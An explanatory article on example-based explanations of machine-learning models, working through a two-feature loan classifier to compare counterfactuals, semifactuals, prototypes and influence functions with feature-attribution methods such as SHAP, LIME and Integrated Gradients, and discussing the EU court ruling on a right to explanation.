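# Explaining a model by examples: counterfactuals, student models and how they compare with feature attribution

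## What is an example-based explanation, and how does it differ from a feature attribution?

An example-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's behaviour by showing particular inputs. These may come from the model's training data, or an algorithm may construct them. For instance, a bank that turns down a loan application might show the applicant a slightly altered application that would have succeeded. A feature attribution would instead give the applicant a score for each item on the form, meant to measure how much that item contributed to the refusal.

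Example-based explanations and feature attributions both belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of models understandable to people. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) sort the field's explanations into examples, feature attributions and function-based explanations. A function-based explanation is a simpler model that turns inputs into outputs itself and so stands in for the original. A student model, which is trained to reproduce the answers of another model (its teacher), can serve as one.

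### A loan model with two features

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers do this in two steps: they compute a number, the score, and compare it with a threshold. Suppose a bank records two features of each applicant, yearly income in tens of thousands (x1) and years of credit history (x2), and computes

s = x1 + 2·x2 − 10.

The bank approves the loan if s is at least 0. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and two years of credit history is the point (4, 2). Their score is 4 + 4 − 10 = −2, so the bank refuses the loan.

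The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the model's output switches from one class to another. For the loan model, it is the line x1 + 2·x2 = 10, which runs through (10, 0), (6, 2), (4, 3) and (0, 5). Applicants on or above the line get the loan. Nobody can draw the decision boundary of a model with hundreds of features, and its formula may have millions of terms. The loan model is simple enough to understand without an explanation, so we can use it to check what explanations do.

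### Kinds of example

*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys the kinds of example and places each relative to the input and the decision boundary. Similar cases are the training examples nearest to the input, by some measure of distance. For the refused applicant, one might be an earlier applicant at (4, 1.5), whom the bank also refused. Prototypes are a small set of examples that together represent the data, or one class of it. Influential examples are the training examples whose removal would most change the model, or its answer to one input.

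A counterfactual example is a changed version of an input to which the model gives a different answer. For the applicant at (4, 2), one counterfactual is (4, 3), since the bank would approve the same applicant with one more year of credit history. Another is (6, 2), where the income is 60,000 instead of 40,000. Which counterfactual is closest to the original input depends on how one weighs a year of credit history against 10,000 in income.

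A semifactual is a changed input that gets the same answer from the model. Even if the applicant earned 59,000, the score would be 5.9 + 4 − 10 = −0.1 and the application would still be refused. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, point out that a good semifactual makes the change as large as possible, usually in a single feature, whereas a good counterfactual keeps its changes small. In their example, a customer is refused a $70,000 loan and learns that a request for $10,000 would also have been refused. The loan size is then probably not the main obstacle, so the customer has reason to ask about something else, such as a credit score.

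Together the two kinds bracket the boundary. With two years of credit history, the answer flips somewhere between 59,000 and 60,000.

### What a feature attribution computes

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define an attribution as a vector with one signed number for each feature. Most of the methods they survey aim for completeness, which means that the numbers add up to f(x) − f(x′), the model's score on the input x minus its score on a reference input x′. The reference input is the case, or average of cases, that the method compares with x. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify using a reference input on the grounds that people who blame an outcome on a cause are implicitly comparing it with what would have happened without the cause. For an image classifier, they suggest an all-black image as the reference.

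For the loan, let the reference input be the average applicant, and let that be (5, 3): an income of 50,000 and three years of credit history. The average applicant scores 5 + 6 − 10 = 1. The refused applicant scores −2, so there is a difference of −3 to divide between two features. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give each feature its weight times the distance of its value from the mean:

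- income: 1 × (4 − 5) = −1
- credit history: 2 × (2 − 3) = −2

The two sum to −3, as they should. Compared with the average applicant, the short credit history lowered the score twice as much as the low income did.

Four ways of computing attributions are common in the literature. The simplest is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one feature changes slightly. In the loan model, the gradient is 1 for income and 2 for credit history for every applicant. It doesn't use a reference input.

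*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. This method makes many variations on the input by switching parts of it off, for example by greying out patches of an image. It records the model's output on each variation and fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one with few terms. Variations close to the original count more in the fit. The weights of the simple model are the attribution.

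SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from the expected score when no feature is known, reveals the features one at a time, notes how far each moves the expected score, and averages over every order in which one could reveal them. With two features there are only four inputs to score:

| Income | Credit history | Input | Score |
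|---|---|---|---|
| average | average | (5, 3) | 1 |
| applicant's | average | (4, 3) | 0 |
| average | applicant's | (5, 2) | −1 |
| applicant's | applicant's | (4, 2) | −2 |

If we reveal income first, the score falls from 1 to 0, and revealing credit history then lowers it to −2. In the other order, credit history lowers the score from 1 to −1, and income then lowers it to −2. Income accounts for −1 and credit history for −2 in both orders, so these are also the averages over the two orders. A LIME-style linear fit to these four rows gives the same two values if it has no complexity penalty. The rows (4, 3) and (5, 2) are also examples in their own right, the first a counterfactual and the second a semifactual.

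Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, moves in a straight line from the reference input to the actual one and accumulates the gradient on the way:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The gradient of the loan score is constant, so the integral is 1 for income and 2 for credit history. Multiplying each by its difference of −1 again gives −1 and −2.

This agreement arises because the model is linear. Suppose instead that a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with a reference input of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the whole output of 1 to the first feature, while Shapley averaging credits half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either method.

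The choice of reference input matters even in the loan example. If the reference is (0, 0), which scores −10, the refused applicant's attributions become +4 and +4, so both features count in the applicant's favour even though the loan is still refused. Sarpong and Commey regard this as correct behaviour, provided people report the reference with the numbers, because changing the reference changes the question being answered. There is a separate dispute about whether the numbers are reliable for complicated models.

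### Scores and boundaries

An attribution divides up a difference in score, while a counterfactual example is a point on or beyond the decision boundary. Two changes to the loan model show how much these differ. If the bank becomes more generous and replaces the −10 in the formula with −7, the applicant at (4, 2) scores 1 and gets the loan. The average applicant's score also rises by 3, so the attributions are still −1 and −2, but the counterfactuals are all different. If the bank instead keeps the −10 and multiplies the whole score by ten, the attributions become −10 and −20, but no applicant's decision changes, so every counterfactual and semifactual stays where it was.

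The applicant therefore cannot tell from "−1 and −2" what would have secured the loan. They would also need to know the threshold and something about how the score behaves between the two inputs. The counterfactual (4, 3) answers the question directly, and anyone with access to the model can check it with a single query. Taken alone, however, it does not show that income matters, whereas the attribution covers every feature.

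### Four ways to judge an explanation

An explanation is faithful if it is true of what the model does or how it does it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because an explanation approximates the model and must lose something. For a student model, the usual measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which student and teacher give the same answer. Fidelity measures how well the student matches what the teacher does, but not how the teacher does it, because two models can agree on every input and still compute their answers differently.

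An example is plausible if it looks like data that could occur. The point (12, −1) scores 12 − 2 − 10 = 0, so it is a faithful counterfactual for the refused applicant, but it is implausible because nobody can have minus one year of credit history. Poché and colleagues note that examples taken from the training data are plausible by definition, though constructed ones may not be. Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" to mean how convincing people find an explanation. "Persuasiveness", a synonym they mention, avoids the confusion.

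Simulatability is how well someone given an explanation predicts the model's answers to other inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested people on it in two ways in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and the explanation, then predicts the output for an edited version of that input.

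Researchers disagree about what simulatability measures. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) presents it as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is a person or a language model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes it as a shift away from faithfulness and towards practical value. The loan example supports keeping simulatability and faithfulness separate. The attributions −1 and −2 are true, and a reader who knows that the model is linear, and has both inputs and the applicant's score, can recover the entire formula from them, but a reader without that background can predict very little.

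Finally, an explanation is useful if people do their own task better with it than without it. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case in which an explanation is useful but not faithful. A system explains a text classifier by highlighting random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the words convincing and the punctuation odd, so they trust the classifier when it is right and make better decisions. The explanation is useful, and persuasive when the classifier is right, but it is never faithful, because the highlighted items had nothing to do with the classifier's answer. It would not help a user predict the effect of changing a word. The counterfactual (12, −1), by contrast, is faithful but implausible, and it is of no use to the applicant. It would still help with simulation, because anyone who knows that the boundary is straight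 and that both (12, −1) and (4, 3) lie on it can work out the whole line.

Researchers disagree about how much the loss of faithfulness matters. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) counts an explanation as successful if further cases don't contradict the picture of the model that a person forms from it. On that view, faithfulness helps but is not necessary. The earlier paper by Jacovi and Goldberg gives an example where faithfulness matters more: a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real grounds. They think this may be the worst case of all. The two positions are compatible if the standard depends on how the person will use the explanation. A false explanation that predicts the model's behavior well is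 enough for someone who only needs to anticipate that behavior, but not for a judge who relies on the stated grounds.

### Who uses them

People subject to a decision are usually most interested in recourse, a change they can make to get a better one. Subhash and colleagues observe that a list of suggested changes for a loan applicant should be short and must contain no false entries, since the applicant may spend months acting on one. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using real cases from the training data can expose other people's records, so a bank could hardly explain its decision by showing one applicant another's file.

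People who use a model to make decisions want to know when to overrule it. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu. The software lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can check this list against medical knowledge and decide whether to accept the prediction.

Developers use explanations to look for faults. The same paper examines a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of the test posts right. LIME showed that one of its answers depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. A developer can tolerate several false leads to find one fault like that. So can a scientist searching a model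 for new hypotheses, since missing a lead may be worse than following a false one, as Subhash and colleagues remark.

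## How is a counterfactual example found, and what does it show?

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In its standard example, a bank could tell a refused applicant that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. The applicant can understand this without knowing how the model works. The bank does not have to describe a model that may contain millions of interacting variables, or reveal a formula that it regards as a trade secret.

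A counterfactual statement assumes that everything else about the applicant stays the same, and many such statements are true of any one decision. Wachter and colleagues say the ideal explanation changes the input values as little as possible, so finding it becomes a search problem.

### The search

The search looks for the input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

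Here x is the original input, f(x′) is the model's score on the candidate, y′ is the desired score, and d measures distance. The squared term is large when the model's score is far from the desired one, and the distance term grows as the candidate moves away from the original. λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to the distance term.

This is much like training a neural network, except that training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights, whereas the search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. It proceeds as follows:

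1. Choose a desired score and a distance measure, and start from a random candidate.
2. With a small λ, move the candidate step by step in whichever direction lowers the total. The gradient of the model's score supplies the direction.
3. Raise λ and minimise again, until the score is close enough to the desired one.
4. Repeat from other random starting points and keep the best result.

The search is repeated because a single run can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering the different results as alternative explanations.

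For the refused applicant at (4, 2), let the desired score be 0 and let d be the squared straight-line distance. The best candidate for each λ is then:

| λ | Candidate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (4.13, 2.27) | −1.33 |
| 1 | (4.33, 2.67) | −0.33 |
| 10 | (4.39, 2.78) | −0.04 |
| 100 | (4.40, 2.80) | −0.004 |

The candidates approach (4.4, 2.8), which represents an income of 44,000 and 2.8 years of credit history. The score is slightly negative at every finite λ, so the bank would refuse all four. In practice, one aims for a score a little above the threshold.

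If the desired output is set too high, the search recommends bigger changes than the person needs. For example, if a model outputs a probability and approves at 0.5, a search with a desired output of 1 continues long after the decision has flipped. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduced DiCE, which replaces the squared term with a hinge loss, a penalty that drops to zero once the score passes the threshold by a set margin.

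### What counts as close

The point (4.4, 2.8) is the closest counterfactual only if distance means straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Under Manhattan distance, which adds up the changes, the closest is (4, 3), with its extra year of credit history. Wachter and colleagues recommend, as a default, Manhattan distance with each change divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much the feature varies across the data. Suppose the MAD is 30,000 for income and one year for credit history. Then a change of 20,000 in income counts for less than an extra year of credit history, and (6, 2) is closest.

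| Counterfactual | Euclidean | Manhattan | Manhattan divided by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4.4, 2.8) | **0.89** | 1.2 | 0.93 |
| (4, 3) | 1 | **1** | 1 |
| (6, 2) | 2 | 2 | **0.67** |

Even the choice of units affects which counterfactual is closest. If the bank records income in thousands instead of tens of thousands, the model gives the same answers, but the closest counterfactual by Euclidean distance becomes about 50 more in income and almost a full extra year of credit history.

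Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT). They asked what would have to be different for the network to predict an average grade. These are the results for two white students, one with a prediction above average and one below:

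| | Stronger student: GPA, LSAT | Weaker student: GPA, LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Actual values | 3.7, 48.0 | 2.7, 18.3 |
| Squared Euclidean | −1.6, 45.9 | 8.4, 20.6 |
| Squared Euclidean, scaled by standard deviation | 3.5, 33.1 | 2.9, 34.1 |
| Manhattan divided by MAD | 3.7, 32.4 | 2.7, 34.9 |

GPA has a much narrower range than the exam score, so on an unscaled measure a change of five grade points counts as small, and the search returns a negative GPA. Scaling prevents this, and Manhattan distance also leaves the GPA unchanged because it tends to concentrate the change in a few features. The data code race as 0 or 1, but the first searches returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0, so the researchers ran each search twice, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and kept the closer result.

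### Why the line to the boundary meets it at a right angle

With Euclidean distance, the closest counterfactual also shows which way the decision boundary runs. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, proved that the line from an input to its closest counterfactual meets the boundary at a right angle wherever the boundary is smooth. Earlier work had shown this only for linear models.

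The proof uses a ball centred on the input that grows until it first touches the boundary. The point of contact is the closest counterfactual. No part of the boundary lies inside the ball, so the two surfaces touch without crossing and have the same tangent plane at that point. A ball's radius is perpendicular to the tangent plane at the point where it meets the surface, so the line from the input to the counterfactual is perpendicular to the boundary.

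In the loan model, the step from (4, 2) to (4.4, 2.8) is (0.4, 0.8). The boundary runs in the direction (2, −1), because 20,000 more income makes up for one year less of credit history. Since 0.4 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0, the two directions are perpendicular. Someone who knows only the two points can use this in reverse and write down the line through (4.4, 2.8) at right angles to the step:

0.4 · (x1 − 4.4) + 0.8 · (x2 − 2.8) = 0

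This simplifies to x1 + 2·x2 = 10, which is the bank's entire decision boundary. One example is enough here because the boundary is straight. If the boundary is curved, one example gives a flat approximation that is accurate only near the counterfactual, and recovering the rest takes many more examples.

The step also has the same proportions, 1 to 2, as the gradient of the loan score. For a nonlinear model, the step is parallel to the gradient at the counterfactual, which can differ a lot from the gradient at the person's position.

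None of this works for (4, 3). The step from (4, 2) is (0, 1), which meets the boundary at a slant, so an applicant who receives this example learns one point on the boundary but not the boundary's direction. Counterfactuals that change a single feature are easier to understand, but they usually don't show this direction.

### What the added requirements cost

The closest counterfactual is often of little use to the person who receives it, so researchers have added requirements that a counterfactual must meet. Each requirement removes candidates from the search, so the distance from the original input to the closest remaining candidate either stays the same or grows.

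| Requirement | Counterfactual for (4, 2) | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4.4, 2.8) | 0.89 |
| Only one feature changes | (4, 3) | 1 |
| Credit history comes in whole years | (4, 3) | 1 |
| Credit history cannot change | (6, 2) | 2 |
| Two options that change different features | (4, 3) and (6, 2) | 1.5 on average |

**Few changes.** According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), existing methods differ mainly in whether they minimise the set of changed features or the total size of the change. DiCE reduces the number of changed features after the search, by resetting continuous features with small changes to their original values as long as the answer stays flipped. For instance, if the search had returned (4.4, 3.1), DiCE could reset the income to 4, because (4, 3.1) still scores 0.2. It could not do this from (4.4, 2.8), because (4, 2.8) scores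 −0.4.

DiCE lets a user limit the range of a feature or list the features that may vary. Its own sample output shows why this is needed. A model had classed a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education as earning $50,000 or less, and one of the counterfactuals for her was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Limits on separate features do not catch every problem, since a search may still recommend a higher degree together with a lower age. Mothilal and colleagues remove such combinations afterwards, using known causal relations between the features.

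**Plausibility.** A method can reject candidates that don't resemble the data. *ACE* (2025) measures how isolated a candidate is from real data points and gives outliers an infinite penalty, so it never selects them, even if they are close to the original input. It also penalizes the number or size of the changes and varies only features that the person can act on.

**Diversity.** DiCE searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ at once and rewards them for being different from one another. Its objective is

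(1/k) · Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) · Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ))

The term yloss is the hinge loss, and K is a matrix of similarities between the counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals, its determinant is 1 − K₁₂², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. The points (4, 3) and (4.4, 2.8) are 0.6 apart by Manhattan distance, so their determinant is 0.61. The points (4, 3) and (6, 2) are 3 apart, so theirs is 0.94. However, the second pair is farther from the applicant, with an average distance of 1.5 instead of 1.1. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1, so the second pair gains 0.33 from diversity and loses 0.2 on distance, and would score better in DiCE.

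Tests of DiCE used four datasets, including data on loans and bail, with up to ten counterfactuals requested for each of 500 people. Nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were distinct and changed the model's answer. Methods without the diversity term returned more duplicates and failures as the number requested went up. As expected, DiCE's examples were further from the original inputs than those from the other methods.

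Making a counterfactual plausible can move it further from the original input. How much further depends on where the data lie, so it is harder to work out from a toy example. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, ran 14 methods on 18 datasets and found that none was best on every measure. The method of Wachter and colleagues and CADEX found close counterfactuals, but these could fall in regions with little data. DiCE was among the methods that changed the fewest features. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which use a generative model of the data to keep candidates realistic, flipped the answer almost every time and came just behind CADEX on closeness. SACE's counterfactuals stayed closest to the data but were much further from the original input. It seems that a method with a good model of the data can find plausible counterfactuals fairly close to the input, though not every method does.

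### Images

The basic search produces unhelpful counterfactuals for images. Wachter and colleagues point out that it is essentially the same search that produces adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that people can barely see but that make a classifier give a completely different answer. An image altered this way is a genuine counterfactual and very close to the original, but someone comparing the two sees nothing that could account for the new answer. Wachter and colleagues suggest that such images lie slightly outside the space of real images. Later methods therefore add a generative model, which has learned from many examples what real images look like.

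Many of these methods use diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it gradually. DiME, the first of them, used the classifier's gradient to steer the process towards the desired class. It was slow, because the classifier needs clean images and DiME had to finish removing the noise at every step to get one. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, found a shorter route. To change a classifier's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", FiRe does the following:

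1. It mixes the photograph with a fixed amount of random noise.
2. It uses the classifier's gradient to find the patch of pixels that most affects the score for "smiling".
3. Inside the patch, it adjusts the noisy image to make "smiling" more probable, with a penalty for visible differences from the original. Outside the patch, it restores the starting values.
4. A generative model predicts a clean image from the noisy one in a single step, and FiRe blends the result into the original photograph around the patch.
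5. The classifier scores the blended image. If the probability of "smiling" has reached a threshold, FiRe stops. Otherwise it goes back to step 2.

Like the objective of Wachter and colleagues, step 3 has one term for the answer and one for the distance. Step 2 is a gradient attribution, so here a feature attribution helps to find the counterfactual. If FiRe runs out of steps before it reaches the threshold, it returns its latest image, so a user has to check that the answer flipped.

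Zeng and colleagues tested FiRe on smiles and age in celebrity photographs, and on pacemakers in chest X-rays. FiRe made 1,000 counterfactuals for the smile task in a little over six minutes, about three times as fast as *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier method that also edits only the regions that matter for the decision. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) uses flow matching instead of diffusion. Its generative model learns to move an image directly towards a chosen class, which takes much less computation than older approaches.

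### Text

You can't adjust a word in small steps, as you can a number, to see whether the score improves. For text, the usual method is to have a language model propose an edit and then run the edited text through the classifier. In a film review, replacing "terrible" with "great" may be enough to change the classification.

In *iFlip* (2026), for example, the language model receives the text, the classifier's label for it, the desired label and an instruction to flip the label with minimal changes. If the classifier changes its label, the language model receives the new label and the classifier's confidence in it, and must make the edit smaller while keeping the flip. Other versions of the prompt include feature attributions or feedback in ordinary language. *FitCF* (2025) supplies a list of words that may have led to the original label. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) describes two other methods,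 FIZLE and FLARE, in which the language model identifies the important words itself before editing them. In all of these methods, the classifier being explained should confirm the flip, because another model may have a different decision boundary.

A language model can also try to produce counterfactuals for its own answers. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this in seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. In one of the small tasks, the model had to predict from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers asked each model about every possible combination of features (1,920 in the income task), so they knew its whole decision boundary and could look up the closest counterfactual for any input.

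When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that flipped their answer, but it usually changed far more than necessary. Asked how a house would have to differ for the model to price it above $1.5 million, o3 gave the biggest house the task allowed in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models often made changes too small to flip their answer. In the income task, the share of counterfactuals that flipped the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Inconsistent answers do not explain the failures. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for one model, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording.

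The models in that study are now well behind the best, and the results may not carry over to newer ones. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses ten open-weight models to examine how model size affects the ability to produce counterfactuals, and whether the edits fall on words that people had marked as evidence for the answer. A user can test any model's counterfactual by entering the changed input in a new conversation, so that the original answer can't influence the next one.

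### What a checked counterfactual proves

Mothilal and colleagues say that counterfactuals are always truthful about the model because they are direct outputs of it. This is right, provided that someone has checked that the model's decision changes, but a counterfactual tells us very little about the rest of the model's behavior. If the bank's model refuses (4, 2) and approves (4, 3), we know only its decisions for those two inputs.

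Those two answers do show that the model must use credit history, because nothing else differs between the inputs. If both features had changed, we would know that at least one of them matters but not which. The boundary must also lie somewhere between the two inputs, and further queries can locate it. Between (4, 2) and (6, 2), for example, we can query the midpoint, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Ten queries find, to within about 20, the income at which the answer changes.

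A counterfactual can leave a feature unchanged even if the model uses it, so the lack of a change does not prove that the feature is irrelevant. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for both black students changed their race to white, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students left race unchanged, even though the network was the same. Wachter and colleagues warn against citing such a counterfactual as evidence that race was irrelevant.

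Calling a counterfactual the closest is a much larger claim, because it means that every nearer input gets the original answer. A single query can refute this claim but cannot confirm it. Mayne and colleagues could be sure only because they had queried every possible input, which is infeasible for a model with many features.

A counterfactual compares the model's answers for two inputs, which doesn't show what happens when something else changes. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes an applicant who plans to follow a counterfactual and assumes that it will still hold when she is two years older. With a complex model, that assumption may be false, so even a true counterfactual can mislead her.

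### Counterfactuals in European law

Wachter and colleagues wrote their paper with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in mind, although they believed it contained no legally binding right to an explanation. They recommended that organisations offer counterfactuals anyway, to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. Other scholars disagreed about the law. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Goodman and Flaxman held in 2017 that the right did exist, while Selbst and Powles argued that the GDPR's provisions, taken together, required explanations in practice.

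The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the matter in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets and told her little about how it had reached that result. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, what the company did tell her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

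The Court held that the GDPR gives people in this position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard.

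In paragraph 62, the passage closest to counterfactuals, the Court says the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise says that this "could in particular be appropriate". The Court therefore permits counterfactual explanations but does not require them, and it does not specify how many changes a company should describe or how it should choose them.

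A single counterfactual would probably not be enough, because the company must also make clear which data it used, and a counterfactual such as (4, 3) leaves out income. A company that believes a fuller explanation would reveal trade secrets must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out national laws, such as the Austrian provision in this case, that deny access as a rule whenever a trade secret is involved.

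## What do similar cases and influential training examples show?

A counterfactual search constructs new inputs, while other methods choose real examples, usually from the model's training data. Real examples are always plausible, but a user also needs to know why a method picked them, because the main methods answer different questions.

| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Which training examples does the model represent most like this input? |
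| Prototypes and criticisms | Which few examples sum up the data, and which ones does that summary miss? |
| Influence functions | How would the model's output change if training had left out a given example? |
| Bayesian Teaching | Which examples would lead a learner to predict the model's answer? |

### Nearest neighbours

Poché and colleagues note that when a search for similar cases compares only the raw features, the result describes the data more than the model and can confuse people. For example, the training case closest to the refused applicant at (4, 2) might be an applicant at (4, 3) whom the bank approved. Newer methods therefore compare the model's internal representations of the inputs. A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the next layer works on. Two inputs are neighbours if their embeddings at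 a chosen layer are close.

The loan model has only one internal number, the score. The applicants at (4, 2) and (8, 0) both score −2, so the model treats them identically, although a loan officer would not consider them similar. The match does not show that an earlier applicant at (8, 0) caused the refusal, since the bank might have ended up with the same formula without that applicant. A similar case also does not show which shared features led the model to match the two. If a model pairs two objects that are both red and round, a person may think that the colour mattered when the model relied on the shape.

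Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, let the neighbours make the prediction. Their method, EBE-DNN, works as follows:

1. Train a network and freeze its weights.
2. Run every training image through it and store the embeddings from one layer.
3. Do the same with the new image, and find the k training images whose embeddings point in the most similar direction.
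4. Predict the most common label among those k images.

Each neighbour has a weight of 1/k, so the k examples account for the whole vote.

The network was ResNet18, an image classifier with 20 convolutional layers. On handwritten digits, EBE-DNN was more accurate than ResNet18 with embeddings from almost any layer. On photographs of animals and vehicles, it was about as accurate as ResNet18 with layers 16 and 19, but much less accurate with layer 15. The number of neighbours mattered less than the layer. On the photographs, ten neighbours gave the best balance between accuracy and a short explanation.

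The neighbours also depend on the layer. For a photograph of a blue car, the early layers returned images with similar colours, the middle layers returned cars with similar hoods and headlights, and the deep layers returned some vehicles that looked quite different.

EBE-DNN's neighbours fully explain EBE-DNN's answer, but they explain ResNet18's only so far as the two models agree. Dong and colleagues compared the models' accuracy but did not measure how often they agree. Two classifiers that are each right on 95% of images can disagree on up to 10% if they never get the same image wrong. EBE-DNN was more accurate on the digits, so the two must disagree on some of them. Even where they agree, ResNet18 reached its answer through its remaining layers, not by a vote among training images.

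### Prototypes and criticisms

In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (2016), Kim, Khanna and Koyejo argued that prototypes alone are rarely enough, partly because people over-generalise from them. Their method, MMD-critic, adds criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly.

MMD-critic needs a kernel k(x, y), a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical examples and usually falls towards 0 as they move apart. Given n data points x, it looks for m prototypes z that minimise the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

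MMD² = (1/n²) · Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) · Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) · Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The first term is the average similarity among the data points, which is fixed. The second rewards prototypes that are close to many data points, and the third penalises prototypes that are close to each other. The algorithm adds one prototype at a time, always the one that improves the total most. It then computes for each remaining example

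w(x) = (1/n) · Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) · Σ k(x, zⱼ)

An example's w is its average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. The criticisms are the examples where w is furthest from zero. A determinant term, like the one in DiCE, keeps the criticisms different from each other.

Suppose the bank has approved four applicants, at (5, 3), (5, 4), (6, 3) and (12, 0), and let k be e to the power of minus the squared distance. If we choose one prototype, it is (5, 3), whose average similarity to the four is 0.43. Then w is about 0.01 for (5, 4) and (6, 3) but 0.25 for (12, 0), so (12, 0) is the criticism. It shows that a high income can be enough without a credit history, whereas someone who saw only the prototype might conclude that the bank requires a few years of it.

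This calculation uses nothing from the bank's model except its four approvals. A developer can involve a model by computing the kernel on the model's embeddings, or by running the model on the chosen examples to look for mistakes. The examples still represent the data as a whole, and there may be none near the decision boundary or near the applicant who wants an explanation.

In a pilot study, people saw a photograph of an animal and chose which of six groups it belonged to, such as red fox or kit fox. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes only, and 55% with the same number of randomly chosen images. Only four people took part, a weakness that Jitkrittum (2017) raised in a talk on the paper. Participants were also asked for the animals' true groups, so the study did not test whether criticisms help people predict a classifier's answers.

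### Influence functions

To find out what a training example did to a model, one could remove the example, train the model again and compare the outputs. With a million training examples, that would take a million training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. An influence function calculates the effect of a tiny change in one example's weight during training, and extrapolates from this to removing the example altogether. If a model has n training examples, removing the example z changes the loss on a test case by about

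(1/n) · ∇L(z_test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The loss L measures how wrong the model is on a case. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

- ∇L(z) gives the direction and strength of the training example's pull on the parameters. It is usually small for an example that the model already fits well.
- H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse accounts for the resistance of the other examples. The parameters move further in directions that hardly affect the loss on the rest of the data.
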